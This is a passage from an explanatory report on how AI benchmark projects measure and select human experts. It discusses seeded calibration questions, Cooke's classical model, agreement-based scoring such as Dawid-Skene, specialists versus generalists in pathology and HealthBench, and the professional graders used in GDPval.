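The mix of true and false claims matters too. Huang and colleagues planned four false claims for every true one, so a 20-question test with that mix would have 16 false claims. Someone who rejected all 20 would score 16 and pass. Separate pass marks for true and false claims would prevent this.

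Asking experts more questions with known answers measures the experts better, but it takes time they could have spent on questions without known answers. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes this trade-off for studies that ask experts for numerical estimates.

### Cooke's classical model

A project can keep everyone and give more weight to those who do well, instead of passing or failing people. The statistician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to do this for questions with numerical answers. The formulas here follow Calleo (2026), *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

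For each question, an expert gives three values. They think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values of the seeded questions will fall into these bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*, with the observed shares, *s*, over *N* seeded questions:

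*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The sum runs over the four bins, and *T* is 0 if the shares match exactly. The calibration score, *C*, is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

People can be well calibrated and still not tell anyone much, for example by giving enormous ranges. The model therefore also has an information score:

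*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), averaged over the questions

Here *r* is the share of the question's whole range that a bin takes up. That range covers all the experts' values and the true answer, plus 10% on each side. Experts who give narrow ranges get a high *I*. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, and is zero if *C* falls below a cut-off. The analyst scores the weighted group as if it were one more expert, and picks the cut-off that gives the group its best score on the seeded questions.

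Suppose two experts answer ten seeded questions, each with a range of 0 to 100. The cautious expert always answers 20, 50 and 80, and the confident one always answers 45, 50 and 55.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| *T* | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration, *C* | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information, *I* | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Share of the weight, with no cut-off | 98% | 2% |

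The confident expert is nearly eight times as informative but gets almost no weight, because the truth fell outside their range six times out of ten. Calibration usually matters much more than information in this model because experts' calibration can differ by a factor of hundreds.

The seeded questions need answers that the organisers know and the experts don't. *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, a study of how people in the United States catch diseases, used 14 questions based on unpublished data. Its organisers did not use publication records to decide eligibility, since this might have excluded qualified people who rarely publish. Cooke would probably approve, since he dismisses citations and status as guides to forecasting skill in an article for Resources, much as Burgman does.

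There is some evidence that the scores reflect real expertise and that the weights help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and information. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed answers from 530 experts to 580 seeded questions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result was a 46% improvement over combining their medians with equal weights. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Much of the benefit therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which doesn't require seeded questions.

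*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* also criticises how Cooke and a colleague had compared ways of weighting experts. They judged the results by calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights, and used the same seeded questions for both steps. This favours weights based on performance on those questions. A fairer test would set the weights with some of the questions and judge the results on the rest.

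The calibration score also assumes that the seeded questions are independent. If someone asks for the price of oil in ten consecutive months and an unexpected war breaks out, a perfectly calibrated expert will probably guess too low several times in a row. The formula counts this as strong evidence of poor calibration. In Calleo's simulations, a test based on the usual score should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts, but this dependence led it to reject up to 68%. In three social-science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seeded questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after accounting for what the expert knows, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones. These results depend on how one models the dependence, and Calleo notes that the choice of model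 also changes conclusions about individual experts.

### Scoring experts without an answer key

In some fields, nobody knows any answers for certain, so there are no seeded questions to test experts with. Two well-known methods try to measure expertise from the experts' judgments alone.

David Weiss and James Shanteau set out one of them in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that an expert has to tell different cases apart and treat similar cases alike. Their index, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio or CWS, divides discrimination by inconsistency. To calculate it, a project shows a judge each item at least twice, then divides the variance between items by the variance between repeated judgments of the same item. (These are the mean squares of an analysis of variance, so the index is the same as an *F* ratio.)

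Suppose two graders each score three research plans twice, and the plans deserve 8, 5 and 2 points out of 10. One grader reads them carefully and gives the best plan 8 and 7, the middle one 5 and 6, and the worst 2 and 3. The variance between plans is 12.7 and the variance between repeated scores is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives a CWS of about 25. The other grader rewards length, and the worst plan is the longest. This grader gives the best plan 2 both times, the middle one 5 and 6, and the worst 9 both times. The variances are now 24.5 and 0.167, which gives a CWS of 147. The second grader ranked the plans backwards but gets a CWS almost six times as high, because length is easier to judge consistently than quality.

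Weiss and Shanteau knew about this problem. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, call a high CWS necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They tested how closely the index tracked accuracy on tasks with clear right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 golfers putted towards a target. People's rankings by CWS correlated with their rankings by accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. That makes CWS useful when there is nothing better, but people in both tasks had a clear goal and no tempting substitute for it, whereas someone grading research plans may be tempted to reward length or polish instead of quality.

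The index also doesn't always separate experienced people from beginners. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various flying conditions. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. It isn't possible to determine from CWS scores alone whether flying doesn't teach people to judge weather or the index doesn't detect what they learn.

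DeepFact measured consistency in a similar way. About a month after the audits, the experts judged the ordinary claims again, with all of the agents' verdicts in view, and repeated 92.7% of their earlier decisions. This shows that the labels are stable, but they could still be wrong, because an expert who misread a paper the first time could easily misread it again.

The other method, the Dawid-Skene model, uses agreement between people. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from differing records. It assumes that each item has a true label that nobody sees, and that each annotator has their own error rates. The idea is that people who are usually right will agree with each other more than people who are usually guessing do.

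In a simple case, how often people agree can reveal how accurate they are. Ana, Ben and Cem each label many claims as true or false. Half of the claims are true, each person is equally accurate on true and false claims, and they make their mistakes independently. If two of them are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, they agree with probability *a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which rearranges to 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

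Suppose Ana agrees with each of the others on 66% of the claims, and Ben and Cem agree with each other on 58%. The three values of 2*a* − 1 are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. For Ana, (2*p* − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for Ben and Cem. These estimates don't require knowing whether any of the claims are true. They can also help settle disputes. If Ana calls a claim true and the other two call it false, the odds that it is true are 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65 to 1. Under the model, the claim is therefore more likely true than false, although a majority vote would call it false.

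Real data are messier, with more labels and different error rates for each of them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps:

- Given each annotator's estimated error rates, calculate how probable each label is for each item. The probability of label *k* is proportional to how common *k* is overall, multiplied by each annotator's probability of answering as they did if *k* were the truth.
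- Given these probabilities, estimate again how common each label is and how often each annotator gives each answer when the truth is *k*.

The analyst starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. The annotators can also be AI models. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) used the method to combine models that detect seizures in newborns. For each model, the method estimates the share of seizures it detects and the share of seizure-free cases it correctly identifies as seizure-free.

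*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the key assumption is that annotators make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. Experts with the same training may make the same errors. Suppose that Ben and Cem are still right 70% of the time but learned the subject from the same outdated textbook, so they now agree on 100% of the claims. Ana still agrees with each of them on 66%. For Ben, the formula gives (2*p* − 1)² = 0.32 × 1 / 0.32 = 1, so he appears to be right every time, and so does Cem. Ana appears to be right 66% of the time. She is the most accurate of the three but now ranks last, and the model will reject her answer whenever she corrects the textbook.

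A more elaborate model doesn't necessarily fix this. GLAD, a related model, gives each annotator an ability, α, and each item an easiness, β, and sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). It can account for items that are hard for everyone, where answers are close to guesses. But annotators who share a misconception agree with each other and are confident, much as they are on an easy item.

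Even when errors are independent, agreement rates alone are not enough to determine each person's accuracy. If Ana were right 10% of the time and the others 30%, they would agree exactly as often as before, so the analyst has to assume that people are better than chance. With only two annotators, there is also just one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two AI classifiers and used 400 labels from human annotators to set the starting values for the Dawid-Skene procedure. The human labels make the method much more credible, but they also mean the project needed known answers after all.

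### Who checks the seeded answers

Mistakes in the answer key for the seeded questions hurt the best experts most. Suppose the 20-question test with a pass mark of 16 uses true-or-false questions, and the key is wrong on two of them. The chance that someone who is right 80% of the time passes falls from 63% to 36%. For someone who is right 60% of the time, it falls only from 5% to 3%, because the weaker candidate more often makes the same mistakes as the key.

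Planted errors are relatively easy to check. In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues verified every one themselves. They only needed to know whether their change had made the sentence wrong, not whether the original was true. A person outside the field can usually tell, for example, that a sentence credits a finding to the wrong paper.

The true claims are harder to verify. A language model and then a person checked each one against the source it cited. Huang and colleagues criticise this way of checking reports elsewhere in the paper, because the cited source may itself be outdated or disputed. This is less of a problem here because they chose narrow claims that leave little room for dispute, but that choice probably makes the true seeded claims easier than most of the claims that experts had to judge.

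About a month after the audits, the experts reviewed the seeded claims, knowing how Huang and colleagues had made them. They agreed with all but one of the answers (99.3%). Knowing how the claims were made may have made them more likely to agree, since it is hard to dispute an error once someone has pointed it out. But they had missed many of these errors themselves, which gave them a reason to look for faults in the test.

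When a study takes its seeded questions from unpublished data, fewer people can check the answer key, because the experts best able to spot a mistake must not see the answers beforehand. The organisers can still use the results to look for errors afterwards. If the experts who score best on the other questions consistently miss one that lower scorers get right, the key is more likely to be wrong than the experts are.

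## Specialists in the subfield, in an adjacent field, and generalists

Questions with known answers show how well people do in the area those questions come from. A chemist who does well on organic chemistry may be much less reliable on physical chemistry, and a project that recruits "chemists" may ask the same person about both. The project could instead look for an in-subfield expert for every question, meaning a specialist in that question's narrow area. It is usually easier to find adjacent-field experts, who specialise in a related area of the same discipline, or generalists, who work across the whole discipline.

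Whether the narrower search is worth the trouble depends on how much accuracy people lose outside their own area. (Staying inside it guarantees nothing, since DeepFact's experts missed many planted errors in reports on topics they had chosen themselves.)

### Measuring the loss

Suppose organic chemists answer 80% of organic chemistry questions correctly and 55% of physical chemistry questions. The 25-point gap may arise because they are working outside their field or because the physical chemistry questions are harder. Comparing two groups on the same questions rules out differences in difficulty, but one group may be more able than the other. If physical chemists score 61% on the organic questions, the 19-point gap could partly mean that the project happened to recruit better organic chemists than physical chemists.

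In a crossed design, both groups answer both sets of questions.

| | Organic questions | Physical questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemists | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Physical chemists | 61% | 76% | 68.5% |
| Average | 70.5% | 65.5% | 68% |

Organic chemists lose 25 points outside their field and physical chemists lose 15, so the average loss is 20 points. The organic questions were 5 points easier overall, which makes the organic chemists' loss look bigger and the physical chemists' loss look smaller by the same amount. Averaging the two losses cancels this effect, as well as the one-point difference in overall ability between the groups.

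The design can't show whether organic chemists cope worse outside their field. The four scores would be the same if they do and the two sets of questions are equally hard, or if both groups lose 20 points outside their field and the organic questions are easier. A third group of generalists who don't lean towards either area could help. If they also scored about 5 points higher on the organic questions, a difference in difficulty would be the better explanation. Their scores would also show whether a generalist is a better substitute than an adjacent-field expert, who averages 58% in this example.

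With 10 chemists in each group and 40 questions in each area, random variation in individual answers gives the 20-point estimate a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The true margin is wider if the loss varies a lot between people or questions.

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, makes the more extreme claim that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble their own field but work differently underneath. A third group could also test this claim. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, so a project has little reason yet to prefer novices to adjacent-field experts.

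Matching people to questions often improves accuracy by less than the loss from a mismatch, because random assignment also produces some matches. With two equally common areas, random assignment gives 68% accuracy and matching gives 78%, a gain of 10 points. With *k* areas and a 20-point loss between any two of them, the gain is 20 × (1 − 1/*k*), or 18 points for ten areas. This estimate is probably too high for areas that overlap a lot.

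### Questions that outsiders fail

These figures apply only if the project chose its questions without looking at who could answer them. To get hard questions, a project might instead keep only those that experts from neighbouring fields get wrong. Scores on those questions would then greatly exaggerate the loss.

Suppose half of the organic questions need only general chemistry, and physical chemists get 90% of them right. The other half need specialist knowledge, and physical chemists get 32% of those right. Their average is still 61%. Organic chemists get 80% of both kinds right. If two physical chemists try every question and the project keeps only the ones both get wrong, about 24% of the questions remain, nearly all of them specialist ones.

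The two physical chemists scored 0% on the surviving questions, while organic chemists still scored 80%. The apparent gap is 80 points, compared with 19 on the full set. Part of the exaggeration is luck, because the two chemists missed some questions that other physical chemists would have got right. A new group of physical chemists would score about 33% on the surviving questions, leaving a gap of 47 points.

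Using new people can't remove the rest of the exaggeration, because the surviving questions are harder for outsiders than most organic chemistry questions. The 47-point gap is the right figure for deciding who should check this benchmark, but it overstates how much worse physical chemists are at organic chemistry in general.

The same filter also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a physical chemist who answers one correctly is marked as failing it. If 5% of the original keys are wrong, and each physical chemist chooses the same wrong answer as the key 10% of the time, both will fail 81% of those questions. Wrong keys will then make up about 15% of the surviving questions. A project that selects questions this way especially needs experts in the subfield to check the ones that remain.

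### Breast specialists and other pathologists

Pathologists diagnose disease by looking at tissue under a microscope. Most see many kinds of tissue, so a study of breast samples can compare those who see a lot of breast tissue with those who see little. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison with 115 pathologists from eight US states. The researchers drew 240 cases at random within diagnostic groups, which avoids choosing cases because the participants had got them wrong.

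Each case had one slide, which participants put into one of four categories. Benign tissue and invasive cancer were the two clearest. The two between them were atypia, which means abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Each participant read 60 slides with no time limit, and together they made 6,900 diagnoses.

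Three pathologists with international reputations in breast pathology set the reference standard. They first read all 240 slides independently, agreed unanimously on 75% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Participants matched the panel's final diagnosis 75.3% of the time, and this rate varied somewhat with their experience of breast tissue.

| Participants | Number | Diagnoses that matched the panel |
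|---|---|---|
| Self-reported breast experts | 27 | 79% |
| Everyone else | 88 | 74% |
| Fewer than 5 breast cases a week | 31 | 72% |
| 5 to 9 a week | 44 | 75% |
| 10 to 19 a week | 31 | 78% |
| 20 or more a week | 9 | 80% |

The five-point advantage for breast experts narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.055). The trend with weekly cases was clearer (*P* = 0.001), and it remained after Elmore and colleagues also adjusted for academic affiliation and practice size. The number of breast cases people read each week may therefore be a better way to identify specialists than whether they call themselves experts. But even the gap between the busiest and least busy readers was only eight points.

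One reason for the small gaps is that the two groups of pathologists weren't very different. Participants counted as experts if they had completed a fellowship in breast pathology or said that their colleagues considered them experts. Of the 27 experts, only six had done a fellowship, and the other 21 qualified on self-reported reputation alone. Breast samples made up at least a quarter of the caseload for only 11 of the 115 participants, so at least 16 of the experts worked mostly on other tissue. All the participants, including the non-experts, had been reading breast samples for at least a year. Someone who never sees breast tissue would probably do much worse.

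The comparison could also overstate how much specializing in breast pathology helps. Pathologists who see many breast cases may be better pathologists in general, in which case some of their advantage would remain on skin or kidney samples. This wasn't tested, because nobody read slides from another organ.

The panel members' apparent specialist advantage is larger, but they were being compared with a standard they had set themselves. Their first readings matched the final diagnosis 90.3% of the time, 15 percentage points above the participants. On 180 slides, all three had agreed from the start, so their readings matched automatically. On the other 60, only about 61% of their individual first readings matched the diagnosis they later settled on.

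Agreement depended much more on the type of lesion than on who was reading the slide. Participants matched the panel on 96% of invasive cancers and 48% of atypia cases. Panel members' first readings matched on only 80% of atypia cases, even though they were helping to set the standard. A smaller comparison, *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, found good agreement for high-grade DCIS, moderate agreement for lower grades of DCIS, and low agreement for two other types of lesion. It included only one specialist, so it can't separate the effect of specialist knowledge from that of the person's habits.

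Judging by these figures, a project could give routine items to generalists and difficult ones to specialists, if the generalists could tell which were which. Elmore and colleagues' participants partly could. They wanted a second opinion on 36% of the slides, and they matched the panel on 63% of those slides, compared with 82% of the others. Sending the slides they were unsure about to a specialist would therefore have covered about 53% of their disagreements with the panel. The rest were on slides for which they hadn't wanted a second opinion.

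### Matching people to questions

The quickest way to match people with questions is to ask them what they specialise in. Some tests of AI models' biological knowledge match questions to experts' specialisms when setting the human score that models are compared with. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on its first open-weight model, reports results on two such tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. One is the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about practical laboratory work on influenza viruses, coronaviruses, poxviruses and other human pathogens. Expert biologists answered only the questions tailored to their own areas. SecureBio reports that a score of 31% is above the experts' median.

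SecureBio reports that experts scored 33% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions about more routine laboratory work. On this test too, experts answered subsets of questions matched to their expertise.

Such low scores from specialists in their own areas are due in large part to the scoring. Each question has a list of statements, and people get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, will get credit only about 30% of the time (0.82⁶).

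This scoring also makes a loss of accuracy outside one's field look larger. If the same person judged 75% of statements correctly in a neighbouring area, 7 points fewer than in their own, their score on whole questions would fall by 12 points to about 18%, a drop of about two-fifths.

Matching experts to questions in their own areas makes the human score a demanding comparison for a model, which has to answer questions from every area. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested on the pathogen questions scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert figure. A single biologist would probably score lower on the whole test than on the tailored questions, but nobody can calculate how much lower from these figures, because the experts' scores come only from their own areas.

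It's unclear from Reflection AI's account whether the biologists named their own areas or SecureBio chose for them. Self-declared areas have the same weakness as self-declared degrees, and even honest labels can be too broad. A question about genetically altering a poxvirus involves both a type of virus and a technique. Someone who lists "poxviruses" may never have used the technique, and someone who lists "genetic manipulation" may have worked only with bacteria.

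Rating how close each person is to each item avoids some of this. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) did so in *ReviewScore*, for a dataset about how often reviewers of AI papers criticise something the paper doesn't do or ask a question it already answers. The annotators were 15 graduate students in AI, in five groups of three with similar research interests. Each group chose eight conference papers relevant to all its members, and all three students judged the reviewers' comments on those papers.

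Each annotator also had a relevance rating for each paper, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- 5 means that the person works on the paper's exact subtopic;
- 4 means an adjacent or overlapping subtopic and regular use of its methods or domain;
- 3 means the same broad area but a different subtopic, so the person may miss finer points;
- 2 means only a tangential connection;
- 1 means that the paper is outside the person's field.

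The average rating was 4.06, and none was below 3. Ryu and colleagues checked the disagreements by hand and traced most of them to two annotators, whose average ratings of 3.13 and 3.50 were the lowest of the 15. Both worked in AI and had helped choose the papers, so even a modest distance from the subject may change someone's judgments.

Closeness to the papers also seems to have mattered more than publication records. The group with the highest average relevance (4.38) had the highest agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.663, and the group with the lowest (3.92) had the lowest agreement, at 0.254. Across the five groups, alpha correlated at about 0.72 with relevance and about 0.20 with the average number of publications. The group with the fewest publications had the second-highest agreement.

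However, five groups are too few to rely on, and without the top group the correlation with relevance falls to about 0.43. The groups also judged different papers. The top group read papers about time series, and the bottom group read papers about prompting language models, where it may be harder to decide whether a criticism is fair. Ryu and colleagues could have separated the effect of the judges from the effect of the papers by having the two groups swap papers, as in the chemists' crossed design.

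The two annotators with low relevance probably did limited harm to the final labels. For most comments, the label was the median of three scores, so one unusual score had little effect when the other two annotators agreed. The median would protect the labels less if two of the three annotators had low relevance.

### The evidence from HealthBench

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, neither the choice of physician nor the physician's specialty seems to matter much. Physicians judged whether a model's response to a health question met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, by 186 physicians. Nearly every pairing of a response with a criterion had exactly two judges, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all pairings.

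Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model that treats each judgment as the sum of an overall average, the physician's general tendency to say yes, the criterion's general tendency to get a yes, and a remainder. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

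Judging cases in one's own specialty made no detectable difference to disagreement (*p* = 0.40). Disagreement also varied little with the specialty a question came from. It was 20.8% in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, for example, and no pair of specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

The 2.4% figure reflects how lenient physicians are overall, which matching would hardly affect, so it is weaker evidence against paying for specialists than the amount of data suggests. In the chemists' crossed design, the two groups averaged 67.5% and 68.5%, so group membership explains about 0.01% of the variation in whether answers were right, even though the chemists scored 20 points lower outside their own fields. In Borgohain and Mariathas's model, an advantage that appears only in a physician's own specialty would be part of the 81.8% of variation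 left unexplained.

People of very different ability can also be equally lenient overall. Suppose half of the responses meet their criteria. A physician who correctly judges 95% of the responses that meet the criteria and 95% of those that don't will say yes half the time, and so will a physician who correctly judges only 60% of each. Physician identity would then explain none of the variation in their judgments.

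A factor that explains a small percentage of variance can also make a large difference. The chemists' 20-point loss explains only about 4.6% of the variation in individual answers, because whether a single answer is right depends on many other things. The 2.4% in HealthBench means that a physician whose leniency is one standard deviation above average says yes about 6.6 percentage points more often than the average physician.

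Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model in which each physician could interpret each criterion differently. These differences accounted for about half of the share they had attributed to the criteria. The 2.4% therefore seems to understate how much the choice of physician matters, although physicians may interpret a criterion differently for reasons other than specialty.

The test of specialty was weak, as Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge. The data identified physicians only by anonymous codes, so the researchers had to guess their specialties. They used a language model to assign each conversation to a medical specialty, then took each physician's specialty to be the most common one among the other cases that physician had judged. The average concentration was 0.42, which apparently means that a physician's most common specialty covered an average of 42% of their cases.

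Family medicine and internal medicine made up 41% of the conversations. If HealthBench's organisers had assigned cases at random, this method would have labelled almost every physician, including the cardiologists, as a specialist in one of those two fields. The real assignments may have partly followed specialty, but the analysis can't show how closely.

Errors of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose physicians disagree with their colleagues on 15% of cases in their own specialty and 25% of other cases. If only 30% of the cases labeled as in their specialty really are, and 25% of the cases labeled as outside it are actually in it, the measured disagreement rates will be 22% and 22.5%, a difference of half a point instead of ten.

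### Agreement and accuracy

Borgohain and Mariathas measured disagreement, which would be a problem even with better data on specialties, because more accurate people don't always agree more. Suppose two generalists share a misconception, so they make the same mistake on 20 cases out of 100, and they get the rest right. They never disagree. If one of them is replaced by a specialist who gets those 20 cases right but 5 others wrong, the new pair will disagree on 25 cases. The specialist is right 95% of the time and the generalist 80%, but the change would look like a loss in a study of disagreement.

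Specialists can also reduce disagreement by making fewer careless or random errors. An average effect close to zero could therefore mean that specialty doesn't matter, or that it prevents some disagreements and reveals others. HealthBench has no separate answer key to check the judgments against, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

The studies that favour specialists have a similar weakness. Ryu and colleagues identified the person who disagreed with the other two in each group of three, but that person is occasionally the only one who is right. Elmore and colleagues scored pathologists by their agreement with a panel of breast specialists. Pathologists who see more breast tissue may agree with the panel more because they know more, or just because they have learned to draw the line between benign tissue and atypia in the same place. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge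 that no evidence shows the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' categories do.

They checked how much their results depended on the panel. On 17 slides, panel members initially disagreed, and their final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' most common diagnosis for these slides, or leaving the slides out, changed the results little. A few unusual diagnoses by the panel are therefore less likely to explain the findings, but the check didn't compare the panel's diagnoses with what later happened to patients.

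Some disagreement would remain even if experts were perfectly matched to cases, because people don't always agree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast samples twice, and their two readings agreed on only 53% of atypia cases. That is close to the 48% on which Elmore and colleagues' participants matched the panel. If people are this inconsistent, a large part of their disagreement with specialists probably comes from borderline slides rather than from a lack of specialist knowledge. Several independent readings would help, whether or not the readers are specialists.

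The kind of judgment required may also explain why specialty had no visible effect in HealthBench. Many of its criteria concern things like whether a response asks for missing information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty or sends someone to emergency care. Interactional expertise is probably enough to judge these, so most physicians can judge them outside their own specialty.

The way questions were written had the clearest influence on disagreement in HealthBench. In a separate process, a group of physicians had labelled some conversations as uncertain because of missing context or ambiguous wording, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in the first group and 13.4% in the second, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation, but the difference is still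 large. For judgments like these, a project would probably gain more by filling in missing details in its questions than by finding a specialist for each one.

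## Contractors, academics and practising professionals

Two specialists in the same subfield can know different things about it. A professor of employment law has probably read more judgments than a solicitor who handles dismissals every week, and can explain where the courts disagree. The solicitor knows which mistakes get a firm sued and what a client can use. The professor therefore seems better suited to writing the answer key for questions with an answer in the literature, and the solicitor to grading a letter to a client.

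The word "contractor" only describes how a project hires someone, so readers who learn that a benchmark used contractors still have to find out what those contractors know. The same person can be a contractor, an academic and a practising professional, for example a law professor who advises clients and does paid annotation in the evenings. A project that needs nurses, brokers and engineers at once can pay a company to supply them, which is usually faster than writing to university departments.

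### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI, relies on practising professionals for most of its benchmark. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. Each task draws on something a professional produced on the job, and includes a request and a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Professionals set the standard for AI models with these finished pieces. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the occupation judged whether models had reached that standard by ranking the finished piece against the models' attempts, without being told which was which.

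Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the experts averaged 14. The researchers also wanted a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. Applicants then had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% contributed tasks. The researchers thank "vendor partners" for their support in the acknowledgements but don't explain what the vendors did, so it's unclear who ran these checks. The quiz came with the training, so it may have tested people on the project's instructions more than on their occupation.

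Asking for management experience probably makes more sense for graders than for task writers. Managers spend much of their time deciding whether other people's work is good enough, but someone who has managed accountants for ten years may not have built a spreadsheet recently.

Patwardhan and colleagues name nearly 60 organisations that had employed some of their experts, including Goldman Sachs, Boeing, the US Department of Justice and Kmart. The list shows that the experts came from many industries, but not what jobs they held or for how long. Someone who spent a summer at Google could have put Google on the list. The project had at least five experts for each of 44 occupations, which makes 220 or more people unless some covered two occupations, but twenty people with three past employers each could account for the whole list.

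The short profiles of nine experts are more useful because each connects a career with a field, though the nine may not be typical. One is a technology lawyer with more than 15 years' experience who had been a partner at several large US firms, and another is a lead industrial engineer with at least five years' experience.

Once people had joined GDPval, their work mattered more than their CVs. OpenAI's researchers read all the early tasks and promoted people whose tasks were consistently good to reviewer. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and trained others. This gives GDPval a clearer basis for seniority than *Xpertbench*. The weak point is the first step, because OpenAI's researchers can't have practised all 44 occupations. They could probably spot a muddled request or a missing file, but not a poor nursing decision. Later reviews partly made up for this, because someone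 from the occupation checked that each task was representative and that a colleague could complete it.

Two graders who judged the same piece of AI work agreed only 71% of the time on how it compared with the professional's. If one called a tie and the other picked a winner, Patwardhan and colleagues counted that as half an agreement.

If one piece in every pair really is better and graders' mistakes are spread evenly, the calculation used for M2-Verify's annotators implies that each grader here is right about 82% of the time. Such mistakes make a model that is worse than the professionals look better than it is. If its work is better on 30% of the tasks, graders will prefer it on about 37% (0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18), because the professional's work is better in most pairs and so more of the mistakes favour the model. Adding more comparisons makes the 37% more precise but doesn't bring it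 closer to 30%.

The real mistakes can't be spread so evenly across models. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, but with an error rate of 18%, they would have preferred even a model whose work was always worse 18% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement was therefore probably below 71% for the strongest models, which they describe as approaching the quality of experts' work. In a separate exercise, other professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings.

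Some of these disagreements may have no right answer, because graders also considered things like structure, style and appearance. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt that told it to check its files carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points. Academics marking the same work for correctness might have ignored the formatting, though a consultant could fairly object that clients can't use correct numbers if they can't read the slides.

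GDPval can't show whether academics would have graded differently, because it had no separate group of academic graders. The benchmarks in earlier sections don't answer the question either. DeepFact used PhD students to check research reports and Xpertbench used professionals to write tasks, so any difference between the two could come from the people or from the work they did.

A project comparing contractors with academics would have to give both groups the same items and score their answers against something neither group decided, such as whether a program runs. If academics wrote the answer key, the academics in the study would have an advantage, much as breast specialists did when other breast specialists set the reference standard.

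### What marketplaces check

AI developers often find professionals through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake AI and Scale AI's Outlier. Mercor has recruited 50,000 experts, according to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Most of the reporting on these companies is about data for training models, but producing that data can be almost the same work as building an evaluation.

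凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist and content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. After an AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV, Mercor offered her a job on condition that she sign a contract, take a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. An evaluation also needs these three things, but nobody told Katya what the project was for.

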